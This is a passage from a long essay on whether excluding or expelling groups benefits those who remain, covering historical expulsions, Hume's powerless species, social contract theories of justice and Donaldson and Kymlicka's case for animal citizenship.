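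| | Estimated effect in counties with more Chinese residents |
|---|---|
| Chinese men in the labour force | −64% |
| White men in the labour force | −28% |
| White men in skilled jobs | −32% |
| White men's expected income, judged by occupation | −4% |
| Manufacturing output | −62% |

Apart from the fall in Chinese workers, these figures reflect slower growth rather than decline, because the region was growing fast. The average county's white population rose from about 4,100 in 1880 to 39,100 in 1940.

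Chinese and white workers often did jobs that depended on each other. Contractors, many of them Chinese merchants, supplied whole teams of workers and arranged their food and housing, so employers in remote places lost this organisation along with the workers. Another possible explanation for the damage is that local businesses lost Chinese customers. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Long and colleagues argue that this effect was probably minor, because Chinese workers sent much of their pay home and because the damage was also large in mining and manufacturing, which sold their goods far away.

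The counties with more Chinese residents might have been heading for slower growth anyway. To check, Long and colleagues looked at eastern counties with the characteristics that had attracted Chinese settlers in the West. These grew faster than other eastern counties after 1880, so the characteristics do not seem to have caused the slowdown. The researchers also found no sign that business had moved to neighbouring counties. But the eastern comparison cannot rule out a cause specific to the West. For example, the estimates account for towns whose ore was running out only crudely, by controlling for whether a county had ever had a mine. The estimates also include the effects of later laws against Asian immigration and of local discrimination.

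The fall in the number of white workers came from men born outside the West, many of whom probably stayed in the East because there was less work to move for. Long and colleagues found no effect on the number of white workers born in the West. The region grew more slowly and some easterners lost an opportunity, but this is weaker evidence that the white men already living there in 1882 became worse off. White miners living in the state where they were born even gained. A separate study by Hoi (2023), which Long and colleagues cite, followed individual American-born men and found that low-skilled workers' wages rose after the Chinese left.

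### Jewish managers and scientists in Germany

Jewish Germans had been full citizens for about sixty years when the Nazis took power in 1933. Their removal comes closest of these episodes to a reversal of inclusion, because it took away rights at every level from people who had long held them.

*Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) studies large companies listed on the Berlin stock exchange, which forced out their senior Jewish managers within a few years of the Nazis taking power in 1933. It compares firms that had employed Jewish managers in 1932 with firms that had not, before and after 1933. The average affected firm's share price fell by about 10 per cent relative to the others and did not recover over the following decade. Dividends and returns on assets also fell. The total loss in market value was roughly 1.8 per cent of Germany's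 national product.

Losses were largest at firms whose expelled managers had university degrees or sat on the boards of many other companies. These firms could not easily find replacements who knew the same bankers and suppliers. Shareholders therefore lost money from the expulsions, while the men promoted into the vacant posts presumably gained.

German universities dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors in 1933. Some departments lost several of their best people, while others lost nobody. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Fabian Waldinger studied the effect on doctoral students in mathematics. When the quality of a department's professors fell by one standard deviation (a measure of how much departments typically differ), its students became 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertations in a leading journal and 10 points less likely ever to become full professors.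 In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found that losing excellent colleagues in their own department had no measurable effect on how much the remaining physicists, chemists and mathematicians published.

The two results distinguish people who depended on the dismissed scientists from those who only worked beside them. Students needed good supervisors, while professors with secure posts could carry on with their own research and might also have had a better chance of getting a vacant chair.

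### When removal benefits those who stay

The Moriscos farmed where land was scarce, and other farmers could take over their fields. The managers' contacts and the Huguenots' skills were much harder to replace, and were lost when their owners left unless they had already passed them on. Removing people can leave more for the rest when they mainly compete for a fixed resource, but it hurts those who need what they supply for their own work. A population that could grow quickly by copying itself might make people compete mainly for fixed resources again, even in a rich economy.

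Both conditions can exist in one place. White miners in the West, who competed with Chinese miners for a limited amount of ore, are the only white men Long and colleagues found to have gained from the Exclusion Act. The Act's effects therefore fit the Malthusian account where that account's assumptions held and contradict it elsewhere.

Incumbents also disagreed with one another because their interests differed. Business owners who wanted Chinese labour and landowners who valued Morisco tenants stood to lose from expulsion, while miners and settlers who wanted land stood to gain. A harmful expulsion could be popular even if everyone understood their own interests, though many white workers in the West probably misjudged theirs.

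The Morisco case refutes the claim that incumbents always lose when a group leaves. It is weaker evidence that incumbents would have lost by including the Moriscos on equal terms, because Spain never tried that. The study compares the expulsion with the exclusion that came before it, when most Moriscos farmed small plots on lords' estates under suspicion from the Church. Moriscos with larger farms and secure rights might have planted mulberries too. Any gain to the settlers came from land that other people had been forced to leave, and it does not justify forcing them out.

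### Whether moral concern keeps widening

Incumbents may include others because their moral views change, whether or not they expect to benefit. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that moral concern has widened from the family and tribe to the nation, then to humanity and then to animals. He thought altruism began as an evolved tendency to help relatives and members of one's group, and that reasoning then extended it. A person who wants to justify his conduct to his neighbours has to give reasons that do not simply favour himself. Once he accepts that his own interests count no more than theirs, he will find it hard to explain why his group's interests should count more than a stranger's. Singer compared reasoning to stepping onto an escalator that takes people further than they meant to go.

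The expulsions are evidence against a steady widening. France protected its Protestants for 87 years and then drove them out, and Germany had one of the most educated populations in the world when it expelled its Jewish citizens. Singer's thesis is compatible with such reversals if it describes a tendency over many centuries, but establishing that tendency would require counting the narrowings as well as the widenings.

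In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen makes a more radical objection to the thesis that the moral circle expands over time. Earlier societies owed duties to gods, ancestors, the dead and sacred places. Some of these duties took up a large part of people's lives, and modern societies have dropped most of them. Gwern also suggests that concern for foetuses and prisoners has narrowed in some respects. The thesis seems true whatever happens because people call it moral progress when a society adds a group to the circle, but don't count the loss when it drops one, on the grounds that the beings in question do not exist or have no interests.

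Gwern's examples differ in strength. Someone who stops sacrificing to a god because he no longer believes in it has changed his mind about what exists, and he may care about others as much as before. The dead did exist, and philosophers dispute whether they still have interests. Prisoners clearly exist and have interests, so any loss of concern for them narrows the circle in the ordinary sense. Gwern's objection therefore shows that Singer's conclusion depends on first deciding which beings to count, but it doesn't show that the circle has shrunk overall.

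Selective memory can distort the case for mutual benefit in the same way. A group that a community keeps can later describe what it contributed, but an expelled group leaves few descendants there to do so, and others decide how to remember it. Ardit traces how Spanish opinion of the Moriscos changed. Writers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries called them poor and idle farmers. Nineteenth-century liberals, who blamed intolerance for Spain's decline, credited them with nearly every advance in its agriculture. Meanwhile, the Church was considering sainthood for Juan de Ribera, the archbishop of Valencia who had pressed for the expulsion. Two historians who supported his cause dismissed the praise of Morisco farming, and he became a saint in 1960.

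## Hume's imagined weaker species: would the strong gain by including it?

In most of the historical cases, the excluded group could help or harm the incumbents. Rome's allies could field an army, English labourers could riot, and Chinese contractors could supply whole teams of workers. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species with no such power. Its members are rational and live among humans, but they are so much weaker in body and mind that they can never resist or make humans feel their resentment, however badly humans provoke them.

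Hume thinks "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat the weaker species gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could have no property, because they would have to give up anything we wanted as soon as we asked. He also denies that the two species would form a society, since a society requires some equality and here one side would only command and the other obey. At most, the weaker species would be protected for as long as people felt kindly towards them.

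Hume says humans actually stand in this relation to animals, and he leaves it to others to decide how far animals can reason. He writes that Europeans were so superior to "barbarous Indians" that they were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position, and they dropped every restraint of justice and even of humanity. In many nations, he adds, men have reduced women to a similar slavery and denied them all property. Men are strong enough to maintain this tyranny if they stay united, but Hume thinks women can usually break up the male alliance by charm and persuasion and so share in the rights of society.

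Hume's wording suggests that the Europeans were mistaken about their position, but he does not say why. The economist Robert Sugden writes in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (2019) that it is hard to know how Hume would show that their conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. Perhaps Native Americans could fight and trade well enough to count as rough equals, but then the injustice would have shrunk as European weapons improved. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, reads Hume as considering a class of slaves whose interests can be ignored by the conventions of justice, as those of animals can.

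### The circumstances of justice

Hume uses the weaker species as one of several examples to support his general claim that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice he mainly means the rules about property and promises. He imagines changing the conditions of human life one at a time and asks whether these rules would still be useful.

| Imagined condition | Why the rules lose their use |
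|---|---|
| Nature supplies everything anyone could want | Nobody needs to divide what is unlimited |
| Everyone cares about others as much as about themselves | Nobody needs a promise to make others help |
| Most people will die of want whatever they do | People may take what keeps them alive, as after a shipwreck |
| A good man falls among violent robbers | Respecting their property would not make him or anyone else safer |
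| One group can never resist the other | The stronger group loses nothing by taking what it likes |

Real societies lie between these extremes. People favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fairness, and they can get plenty from nature if they work for it. Philosophers call these conditions the circumstances of justice. Moderate scarcity gives people something to divide, and rough equality of power gives each of them a selfish reason to leave the others' shares alone.

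Sugden draws on Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* to define the kind of rule Hume had in mind. Such a rule must meet four conditions, and everyone must know that it meets them.

1. Everyone follows the rule.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Each person prefers to follow it as long as the others do.
4. Everyone prefers the rule to having no rule.

Two equally strong farmers who leave each other's barns alone meet all four conditions, because each would lose more from a feud than he could gain from a raid. If one becomes unable to resist, the third and fourth conditions fail, because the other can raid his neighbour's barn without risking his own.

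Hume's theory also explains how justice can spread. Rules that begin within a family extend to a group of families, and then to separate societies once they start dealing with one another. But justice spreads only as far as the rules are useful to those who keep them, so it need never reach the weaker species. This differs from Singer's account of the expanding circle, in which reasoning can lead people to extend moral concern to any being with interests.

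### Gauthier's bargain

The best-known modern version of this theory is the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He asks how it can be rational for people who care only about their own interests to accept any limit on pursuing them. His answer starts from situations in which everyone does worse if each person pursues his own interest.

Hume described two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each can save 6 sacks of corn alone and 10 with the other's help, and that helping takes effort worth 1 sack. If both help, each ends up with 9. But the farmer who receives help first can refuse to return it and keep 10. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so both end up with 6.

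Gauthier argues that a rational person would become someone who keeps such bargains with others who will keep them too. People can often tell who is trustworthy, and they offer help only to those they trust, so a trustworthy farmer gets 9 sacks while a known cheat stays at 6. But a farmer who helps a neighbour who can never help with a harvest ends up with 5 sacks instead of 6.

Gauthier does not let people bargain from gains they made by worsening another's position, so a slaveholder could not demand payment for giving up what he had taken by force. But this restriction binds only people who expect to gain by cooperating with each other. Gauthier accepted the consequence, writing in a passage Sugden quotes that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

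### What the strong would give up

If newcomers can neither help nor harm the incumbents, the first two premises of the argument for mutual benefit are false. The newcomers have nothing to trade, and the incumbents can exclude them without needing guards, risking revolts or wasting talent. Any land or food the newcomers receive is a loss to the incumbents. The newcomers may gain a great deal from inclusion, but the argument gives the incumbents no reason to agree to it.

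Hume's creatures are powerless but not necessarily useless, since he imagines them obeying orders, yet their usefulness does not help them. In the earlier example of food and tools, the incumbents gained more from force than from trade only if four or fewer guards could hold a captive toolmaker. Hume's species needs no guards, so the incumbents can take the toolmaker's six tools without giving up the 9 units of food they would have to trade for them.

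There is one exception, which Hume does not discuss. Creatures that keep nothing have little reason to work well. Suppose they make 6 tools under orders, all of which the humans take, but would make 14 if they could count on keeping half. A right to half the output would benefit both sides, because the humans would get 7 tools instead of 6 and the creatures would get 7 instead of none. But once the creatures had made 14 tools, the humans could take them all. The creatures expect this, so they go on making 6. This commitment problem leaves the humans one tool worse off, because they are too powerful to make a believable promise.

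Hume was therefore wrong to say that such power never inconveniences those who use it. Humans might even gain by setting up courts that could stop them from taking everything. But that gain gives them a reason to grant only the rights that increase what they receive, and no reason to include creatures that can produce nothing.

### Whether humanity is protection enough

Sugden defends Hume by pointing out that duties of humanity can be as strict as duties of justice. Hume wrote that a rich man has a moral obligation to share some of his surplus with people in need. The law in eighteenth-century Britain required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes. On Sugden's reading, the two kinds of duty differ in what causes people to feel obliged, but they have equal moral force and an equal claim to legal backing. A law could therefore protect the weaker species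 even if justice did not require it.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Hume would permit cruelty. But a duty of gentle treatment still leaves the creatures without property, so a kind master could move them off the land they live on whenever he wanted to use it. Hume also says that Europeans threw off humanity together with justice, which suggests that humanity is unreliable without some equality of power.

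### Barry and impartial judgement

The British political philosopher Brian Barry took up the weaker party's case in *Theories of Justice* (1989), in a section called *Why Not Noah's Ark?* He thinks Hume's theory explains very well when people will observe moral limits. It accounts for victors who kill and enslave the defeated, for European settlers who nearly exterminated the native peoples of North America and Australia, and for the human treatment of animals. But he denies that it can justify any of this, because what rational people would agree to for mutual advantage can differ from what an impartial judge could approve.

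Barry calls the second view justice as impartiality. According to a review of his book in the London Review of Books, he believes that both Hume and the American philosopher John Rawls tried each approach at different points. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose in an "original position", without knowing their own strength, talents or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be one of Hume's creatures would not agree that the strong may take whatever they like.

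Rawls was less sure about animals. He held that justice is owed to beings able to give it, and he included infants because they can develop this ability. He considered cruelty to animals wrong but left them out of his theory. Barry asks why a monkey or a dog could not have a representative in the original position if a day-old infant can. In principle, we could add representatives of all sentient beings, who would then negotiate without knowing their species.

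Hume's creatures are an easier case than animals because they can reason. In his notes *Contractualism on animals*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers sets out a view on which all rational agents have moral standing and nothing else does. On that view, Hume's species would have the same basic rights as humans, however weak it was, while dogs would have none.

Barry partly acknowledges a limit to his argument. He doubts that it helps to ask what rules someone would choose if he might turn out to be a cat or a flea. If bear-baiting makes bears suffer, that is already a reason to condemn it, and imagining oneself as a bear adds nothing. So the argument depends on the premise that the suffering of the weak counts, and anyone who rejects it has no reason to accept the contract. Impartiality also gives the strong no selfish reason to obey. Robert Garner (2012), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, observes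 that a contractual argument for animals would usefully add to the arguments from rights and from utility. A contract based on impartiality can provide such an argument, but it does not show that humans would gain.

### Nussbaum's other reasons for cooperation

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum rejects the assumption that people live together only for what they can get. She argues that they also cooperate out of compassion, love of justice and a wish to share their lives with others. She begins with what each being needs to live with dignity, so a person's claim does not depend on what they can produce.

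The same problem arises between countries. Nussbaum (2005), in *Mutual Advantage and Global Inequality*, begins with United Nations figures showing that the ratio of average income in the richest country to that in the poorest rose from about 3 to 1 in 1820 to 72 to 1 in 1992. If claims of justice required rough equality, the poorest countries' claims would have become weaker as the gap widened.

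Nussbaum is right that many people act from such motives, as parents of severely disabled children do every day. But this changes what "benefit" means. If incumbents want the newcomers to flourish, inclusion gives the incumbents something they want, so it can count as mutually beneficial even if it leaves the incumbents poorer. By this standard, any sacrifice people make gladly is a gain for them. We would also have to count as a benefit the satisfaction some white Southerners took in segregation. And Nussbaum's reply can persuade incumbents to include Hume's creatures only if the incumbents already have these motives or can acquire them.

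### Whether mutual advantage can cover the weak

Peter Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, defends the theory on its own terms. He argues that critics have assumed a "Contribution Requirement", under which only those who contribute to the gains from cooperation may share in them, and that a theory of mutual advantage can do without it. He supports this with a game, which the philosopher Lina Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, describes in the fuller version from his later book.

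1. People meet in pairs, again and again. One of each pair is a provider, who has a good to divide.
2. The other may be an active recipient, who can refuse an unfair offer and destroy the good. Or he may be inactive and unable to do anything, as people are when they are very young or seriously ill.
3. Everyone is inactive some of the time, and a few people may be inactive all of the time.
4. Providers are supposed to give half to anyone who has not broken the rules. A provider who gives less gets nothing when he is next a recipient, and active recipients reject his offers.

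Active people can do better under this rule than if they shared only with those who could retaliate, because each of them will sometimes be helpless. Even someone who happens to meet only inactive recipients whenever he is the provider gains from the rule if he is inactive himself more than about 29 per cent of the time.

Under the rule, people who can never provide anything also get food. This counters the criticism that mutual advantage cannot possibly protect the vulnerable. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes that criticism from the objection that such protection is not guaranteed. Eriksson raises a related point, asking why self-interested people would choose this rule when a better one is available to them.

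Suppose ten workers are each ill one year in five, and two other people can never work. A healthy worker produces 100 units of food a year, so the ten produce 800 in an average year.

| Rule | Each worker's income | Income of each person who cannot work |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 when healthy, 0 when ill | 0 |
| Sharing among all twelve | 67 every year | 67 |
| Sharing among the ten workers | 80 every year | 0 |

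If a year without food is fatal, sharing among all twelve is mutually beneficial compared with no sharing, because every worker gains from it. But the workers would have even more if they left out the two who will never work. They would have a selfish reason to include those two only if they could not tell who would recover, and in most real cases they can tell.

Sugden agrees that the relationship with those two people is not mutually advantageous. His own example is the collections some British workers held for sick workmates before the welfare state. Once such a practice exists, he thinks, people may readily extend it to someone who could never pay in, because refusing would be inhumane. This is a plausible account of how real schemes grow, but the motive for extending them is humanity, which Hume had already relied on to protect the weaker species.

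Another reply is that the weak contribute in ways that others overlook. *Justice through trust* (Silvers and Francis, 2005) proposes a social contract built on trust instead of bargaining, and suggests that disabled people contribute by trusting others. Eriksson answers that people don't have to be disabled to be trusting, so the extra benefit of including disabled people may not outweigh the disadvantages. Treating love as the contribution has a similar difficulty, because if people had to make someone stronger feel loved in order to eat, the stronger person could abuse them freely.

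Hume's species is an even harder case for Vanderschraaf than disabled humans are, because any healthy human may become disabled but none will ever become one of the creatures, and everyone can tell the two species apart. Vanderschraaf worries that his theory may be too inclusive, because without the Contribution Requirement it might require people to extend justice to embryos and some animals. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, thinks that a contract theory can secure decent treatment for many animals, though with less standing than people have. Even if they are right that self-interested people could adopt such rules, the strong would need a further reason to choose them over rules that excluded Hume's species.

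### Humans as the weaker species

Now suppose that humans live among rational beings so strong that nothing humans do could hurt them.

| Theory | Basis of a claim to justice | Whether powerless humans would have a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Enough power to make mistreatment costly | No, though the stronger beings should treat them gently |
| Gauthier | Being worth cooperating with | Only while humans are more useful as partners than as prey |
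| Vanderschraaf | Living under rules that cover those who cannot contribute | Only if the stronger beings have such rules |
| Carruthers | Being a rational agent | Yes |
| Barry | Having interests that an impartial judge would weigh | Yes |
| Nussbaum | Having a dignity and needs of one's own | Yes |

The last three theories all imply that the stronger beings would wrong humans by treating them as Hume allows the strong to treat his imagined creatures. But the stronger beings could go unpunished, so humans would be safe only if those beings cared about acting rightly. Hume's laws of humanity would protect humans no more reliably, because he explained them by sympathy, a feature of human psychology that other beings might not have.

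The basis of the claim also matters. Stronger beings might reason so much better than humans that they set the standard for a rational agent above the human level, just as most people set it above the level of dogs. Humans would be much less likely to fall below a standard based on the capacity to suffer. So humans have some reason to prefer Barry's ark to Carruthers's contract, even though the ark would require them to give up many of their present uses of animals.

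Reversing the example does not refute Hume or Gauthier. Their followers can consistently say that humans would hate living under such masters and still have no claim of justice against them. But most people who imagine themselves in the weaker position believe the masters would wrong them by taking their homes and children. Anyone who believes this must reject the view that justice depends on power, and so cannot use weakness as a reason to deny justice to Hume's creatures.

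### Power that changes hands

Hume's species is permanently weak, but real groups can gain power. Suppose that each year one of two peoples is strong enough to rob the other. The robbers gain 30 and the victims lose 50, since fighting destroys some of the goods. A people that is always strong gains 30 a year, but one that is strong half the time loses an average of 10, so it would be better off under a rule against robbery. Each side prefers the rule if it expects to be the weaker one more than 37.5 per cent of the time.

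The rule can also survive without anyone to enforce it if power keeps shifting between the peoples. Suppose a robbery brings in 30 now but ends the truce, and the robbers then lose an average of 10 a year. Peoples that look more than three years ahead will keep the rule.

If power instead shifts once and permanently, the side that expects to lose it has every reason to propose a rule against robbery, but the side that gains it will have no selfish reason to keep the rule. Powell found this problem in bargains that change the parties' future strength. Once the old rulers are permanently powerless, the new rulers can gain nothing by rewarding them for past kindness, even if the old rulers were kind in the hope of being treated kindly later.

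## Domesticated animals as fellow citizens

Hume thought that animals are in the position of the powerless species he imagined, and that people owe them kindness but not justice. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka agree that humans hold nearly all the power, but they conclude that humans owe many animals citizenship. They set out this theory in *Zoopolis* (2011) and revised it in *Animals and the Right to Politics* (2025).

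They begin from the view, common among defenders of animal rights, that nobody may kill, confine or exploit a conscious being. This rule leaves most political questions open. In GBS Schweiz's interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, Kymlicka gives the example of an aeroplane that has just landed. Every passenger has the same human rights, but some are citizens and others are tourists or students, so they have different rights to stay, work and vote. He thinks animals' relationships with human societies vary in a similar way.

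### Citizens, neighbours and foreign peoples

The theory sorts animals by whether they share a society with people and whether they share a territory with them.

| Animals | What they share with people | Standing | What people would owe them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domesticated, such as cows and dogs | Society and territory | Co-citizens | Care and a say in common rules |
| Liminal, such as pigeons and raccoons | Territory only | Denizens | Secure residence, no avoidable harm |
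| Wild, such as animals of remote forests | Very little | Self-governing communities | Land of their own, no invasion |

Donaldson and Kymlicka regard liminal animals, which live among people without being domesticated, as denizens, who have a right to live in a place without belonging to its society. In Kingston, their own city in Canada, swans, beavers and coyotes share the land but take no part in human life. They think the city may not simply build a highway that endangers these animals or cuts them off from what they need, but it may scare coyotes away from people.

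*Zoopolis* described wild animal communities as sovereign. In *Doing Politics with Animals*, Donaldson told Meijer that the word was perhaps unhelpful because some readers took it as a defence of the modern nation state. She now speaks of self-government. People would give up their claims to many remote areas and deal with the animals there somewhat as one country deals with another.

This assumes that animals can govern themselves. For Donaldson and Kymlicka, a group has solved the first problem of politics if it settles disagreements peacefully. One of their examples is a troop of olive baboons whose dominant males died of tuberculosis. The survivors, led by adult females, became more tolerant, and young males who joined from other troops learned the new habits. The change outlasted every baboon that had lived through it. This is good evidence that baboons pass on social customs, but one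 troop provides little evidence about animals in general. Cochrane (2026), in *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, is much more doubtful that animal communities have established peace and order, because harm and violence are routine within them.

### Three premises for co-citizenship

The argument for making domesticated animals citizens has three premises.

1. They already live in human society under human government. People decide where they live, whether they breed and when they die.
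2. Humans made them dependent, by confining and selectively breeding them.
3. They can take part in a shared society, because people could only domesticate species able to trust and communicate with them.

The first premise would give domesticated animals a strong claim under the all-subjected principle, if that principle covered them. The second explains why humans cannot turn them loose. Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, compare them with people whom a society brought in as slaves. Justice required that society to accept freed slaves as full members rather than send them to Africa. The comparison is persuasive about where domesticated animals may live but less helpful about what their membership should consist of, because freed slaves, unlike these animals, could use a vote.

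Bailey (2013), reviewing *Zoopolis*, distinguishes three functions of citizenship. It gives people a right to live in a country, makes their interests count towards the public good, and lets them help make the laws. Small children have the first two without voting, so someone who rejects the third premise could still accept that cows are citizens in the first two senses.

Kymlicka and Donaldson's list of rights includes residence, health care, safe working conditions, retirement, and rescue from fire and flood. American law already includes a small part of this list. Officials told people leaving New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina to abandon their pets, and many refused to go. Federal legislation then required emergency services to prepare to rescue companion animals, though not farm or laboratory animals.

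Animal citizens would have duties too. Dogs would have to learn not to bite, and animals might do work that suited them, such as sheep grazing around solar panels. Kymlicka approves of a hound tracking a lost child, since hounds like following scents. He objects to show-jumping because trainers usually have to "break" the horse, and he has similar doubts about guide dogs.

The case of Bill and Lou, two oxen who ploughed fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years, shows the difference citizenship might make. When Lou injured his leg, Bill would not work with another ox. The college decided to kill them and serve them as hamburgers. A sanctuary offered to keep them at no cost, but the college refused, reasoning that retired oxen would consume resources and emit greenhouse gases without saving any tractor fuel. Had they been citizens with a right to retire, they could have gone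 to the sanctuary.

### Taking part without speech

Animals cannot debate a law or fill in a ballot. Donaldson and Kymlicka apply to animals the idea of dependent agency, which they borrow from writers on disability. Those writers argue that people unable to put their views into words can still shape their own lives if others learn to understand them.

1. People offer the animal real alternatives, such as a barn near humans and a distant pasture.
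2. The animal chooses by going to one of them, staying away or resisting.
3. People who know the animal well interpret what it did.
4. They change the surroundings or the rules, then watch how it responds.

Domesticated animals have to be able to choose whether to live on a farm at all, not just small things such as which bedding a hen prefers. Kymlicka and Donaldson expect that many horses would choose to spend more time with other horses and less with people, while many dogs might want more human company. This kind of politics depends on humans and animals meeting face to face, so they call its setting the agora, after the public square of ancient Greek cities.

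Critics reply that political action requires an intention to change political arrangements, which animals probably cannot form. Donaldson prefers the political theorist Sharon Krause's view that agents need only affect the world in ways that express their own experience and will. By that standard, Bill's refusal could have been a political act. But this kind of agency depends on how others respond, and the college responded by planning to kill him.

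In practice, the interpreters may also have something to gain. Green Mountain College said that moving to a sanctuary would be too stressful for the oxen. Kymlicka and Donaldson dismiss this claim as self-serving, but they acknowledge that animal citizenship depends on human good will. An animal's experience also limits its choices. If a cow has never seen a wood, staying in the barn doesn't show that it would reject the wood. A cow that runs from a needle is reacting without comparing the pain of the injection with the harm of pneumonia.

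Antoine Grandjean (2014), in *Political Animals?*, objects that animals cannot be citizens because they are innocent, in the sense that they are not responsible for what they do. Kymlicka and Donaldson would answer that young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities are citizens, and that a citizen needs only the ability to adjust to shared norms. Their answer is a good reason not to require responsibility for membership. Still, some members of any community have to answer for its laws, and in a mixed community those members would all be human.

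### Evidence from sanctuaries

A few farmed-animal sanctuaries have tried to let their animals shape the community. Blattner, Donaldson and Wilcox, in *Animal Agency in Community* (2020), studied one of them, VINE Sanctuary in Vermont, where more than 600 animals of about 18 species lived on 100 acres. Eight researchers spent four days there in April 2018. They watched the animals, helped with feeding and fence-building, and asked the staff about individual animals' histories. They came with questions but no hypotheses, and later sorted their notes by theme.

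Many animals chose their own places. Ducks took over a coop meant for roosters, and two chickens refused to leave the infirmary after they recovered. A rugged upper pasture was separated by a gate from a gentler area that several species shared, and many cows asked to cross by standing at the gate until someone came. Staff usually encouraged frail cows to live in the gentler area, but they let one join the upper herd after she repeatedly made clear that she wanted to. After seeing how the birds reacted to their daily health check, staff began to handle them as they left the coop in the morning instead of catching them in the open.

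These last two cases are the best evidence for dependent agency, because the animals' behaviour changed what people did. The researchers also noticed how carefully large animals moved. Cows stepped over birds, and horned cows did not use their horns to drive others from food.

Sanctuary staff told Blattner and colleagues that the roosters had once begun to bully one another. The sanctuary took in 90 hens, and the mood improved "almost overnight". The researchers attribute much of the improvement to the hens' preference for less violent roosters. The roosters may also have had less to fight over once there were more hens.

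The researchers visited for only four days and had no second site for comparison. They relied on staff for much of what they learned about earlier events. Donaldson had helped create the theory under study, and two of the researchers disclose that they had given money to VINE. A sceptical observer might have described some scenes differently, such as the one in which geese seemed to tell the visitors to go away.

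VINE's animals also live under a good deal of human control. Staff fence them in, give them medical treatment they resist and sometimes sterilise them. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and attribute some of them to conditions outside the sanctuary, where an escaped cow could be impounded or die. The study shows that animals can influence rules when people want them to, but it cannot show how people who needed income from the animals would behave.

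Most sanctuaries have a more modest aim. They typically care for rescued animals, prevent them from breeding and present them to visitors as ambassadors for animals still on farms. In *Farmed Animal Sanctuaries* (2015), Donaldson and Kymlicka counted at least 50 in the United States that were open to the public in some way. Many look like the farms in children's books, which may confirm visitors' belief that these animals belong on farms. Donaldson and Kymlicka found no systematic research on whether visitors changed their diets afterwards.

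### Whether domestication was a bargain

Some writers have argued that people and domesticated animals already benefit each other. In *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), the science writer Stephen Budiansky claims that certain species in effect chose domestication. Wolves and wild cattle that tolerated people could find food and protection near settlements, so they left more offspring. Their descendants now live all over the world, while wolves have lost much of their range and the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct.

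A large population is a success for a species, but it may not benefit the animals in it. Suppose 100 wild animals each live ten good years, and a farm replaces them with 10,000 descendants that each suffer for six months. The population has grown a hundredfold, but every animal is worse off than its ancestors. In reality, breeders have produced hens that lay almost every day, which makes them prone to cancer.

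The philosopher Clare Palmer criticised the idea of such a contract in *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract* (1997). Parties to a social contract are supposed to agree freely, which domesticated animals never could. They also cannot withdraw, because breeding has changed their bodies and temperaments so much that few could live as their ancestors did. She also worries that calling domestication a contract makes human power over animals look legitimate.

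Budiansky could reply that he is describing evolution and does not mean that animals literally agreed to anything. This defends his history but gives up whatever moral support the word "covenant" provided. Even if early domestication benefited both sides, a modern farmer cannot justify a cage by pointing out that wolves once found food near human camps, because humans alone have since changed the terms of the relationship.

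In *Animals and Why They Matter* (1983), Mary Midgley argued that all human societies have been mixed communities of people and animals. Humans tamed animals partly by force, but taming also depended on the animals' ability to form bonds with individual people and learn their signals. Owners had to understand their animals in turn, since someone who ignores an ox's moods will not plough well with it. Midgley accepted that people care most for those close to them, but denied that only other humans can be close to them.

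Midgley's account supports the premise that animals can take part in a shared society, and it does not rely on an imagined agreement between them and humans. But it does not show that the mixed community is fair, since people who understood their animals well still killed them. Kymlicka thinks domestication was wrong in both motive and method. He still opposes the proposal by some defenders of animal rights to sterilise domesticated animals until they die out, because it would wrong the animals now alive.

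### What people would give up

Under this theory, people would have to stop farming animals for meat, milk, eggs and fur, and end hunting, zoos and invasive experiments. Kymlicka doesn't think a commercial dairy industry could be just, since it has to keep cows pregnant, take away their calves and dispose of the males. He can imagine people caring for a few cows or hens and using a little surplus milk or some eggs.

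People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, according to United Nations food statistics. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated in *Reducing Food's Environmental Impacts Through Producers and Consumers* (2018) how much people get from animal farming and how much land it uses.

| | Share from meat, farmed fish, eggs and dairy |
|---|---|
| World's calories | 18% |
| World's protein | 37% |
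| World's farmland | 83% |

By one estimate, a world without animal products would need about three-quarters less farmland. Most of the land freed would be pasture, but cropland would also shrink by about a fifth, because people would eat crops directly instead of feeding them to animals. Humanity as a whole could therefore feed itself. People would lose foods they enjoy and much of their cooking tradition, and farmers and slaughterhouse workers would lose their livelihoods. Herders on dry land where crops fail could lose their main source of food.

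Some consumers might gain from a general ban on animal foods even though they would not give up meat on their own. Suppose a household values animal foods at 300 dollars a year more than the plants it would eat instead, and would value the reduction in pollution and disease at 400 dollars a year if everyone stopped. If it stops alone, it loses 300 dollars and gets almost nothing back. Under a ban, it gains 100 dollars. A household that values animal foods at 1,000 dollars more than plants, with the same 400-dollar benefit, loses 600. Nobody knows how many households would gain or lose, but most people's present habits suggest that many would consider themselves worse off.

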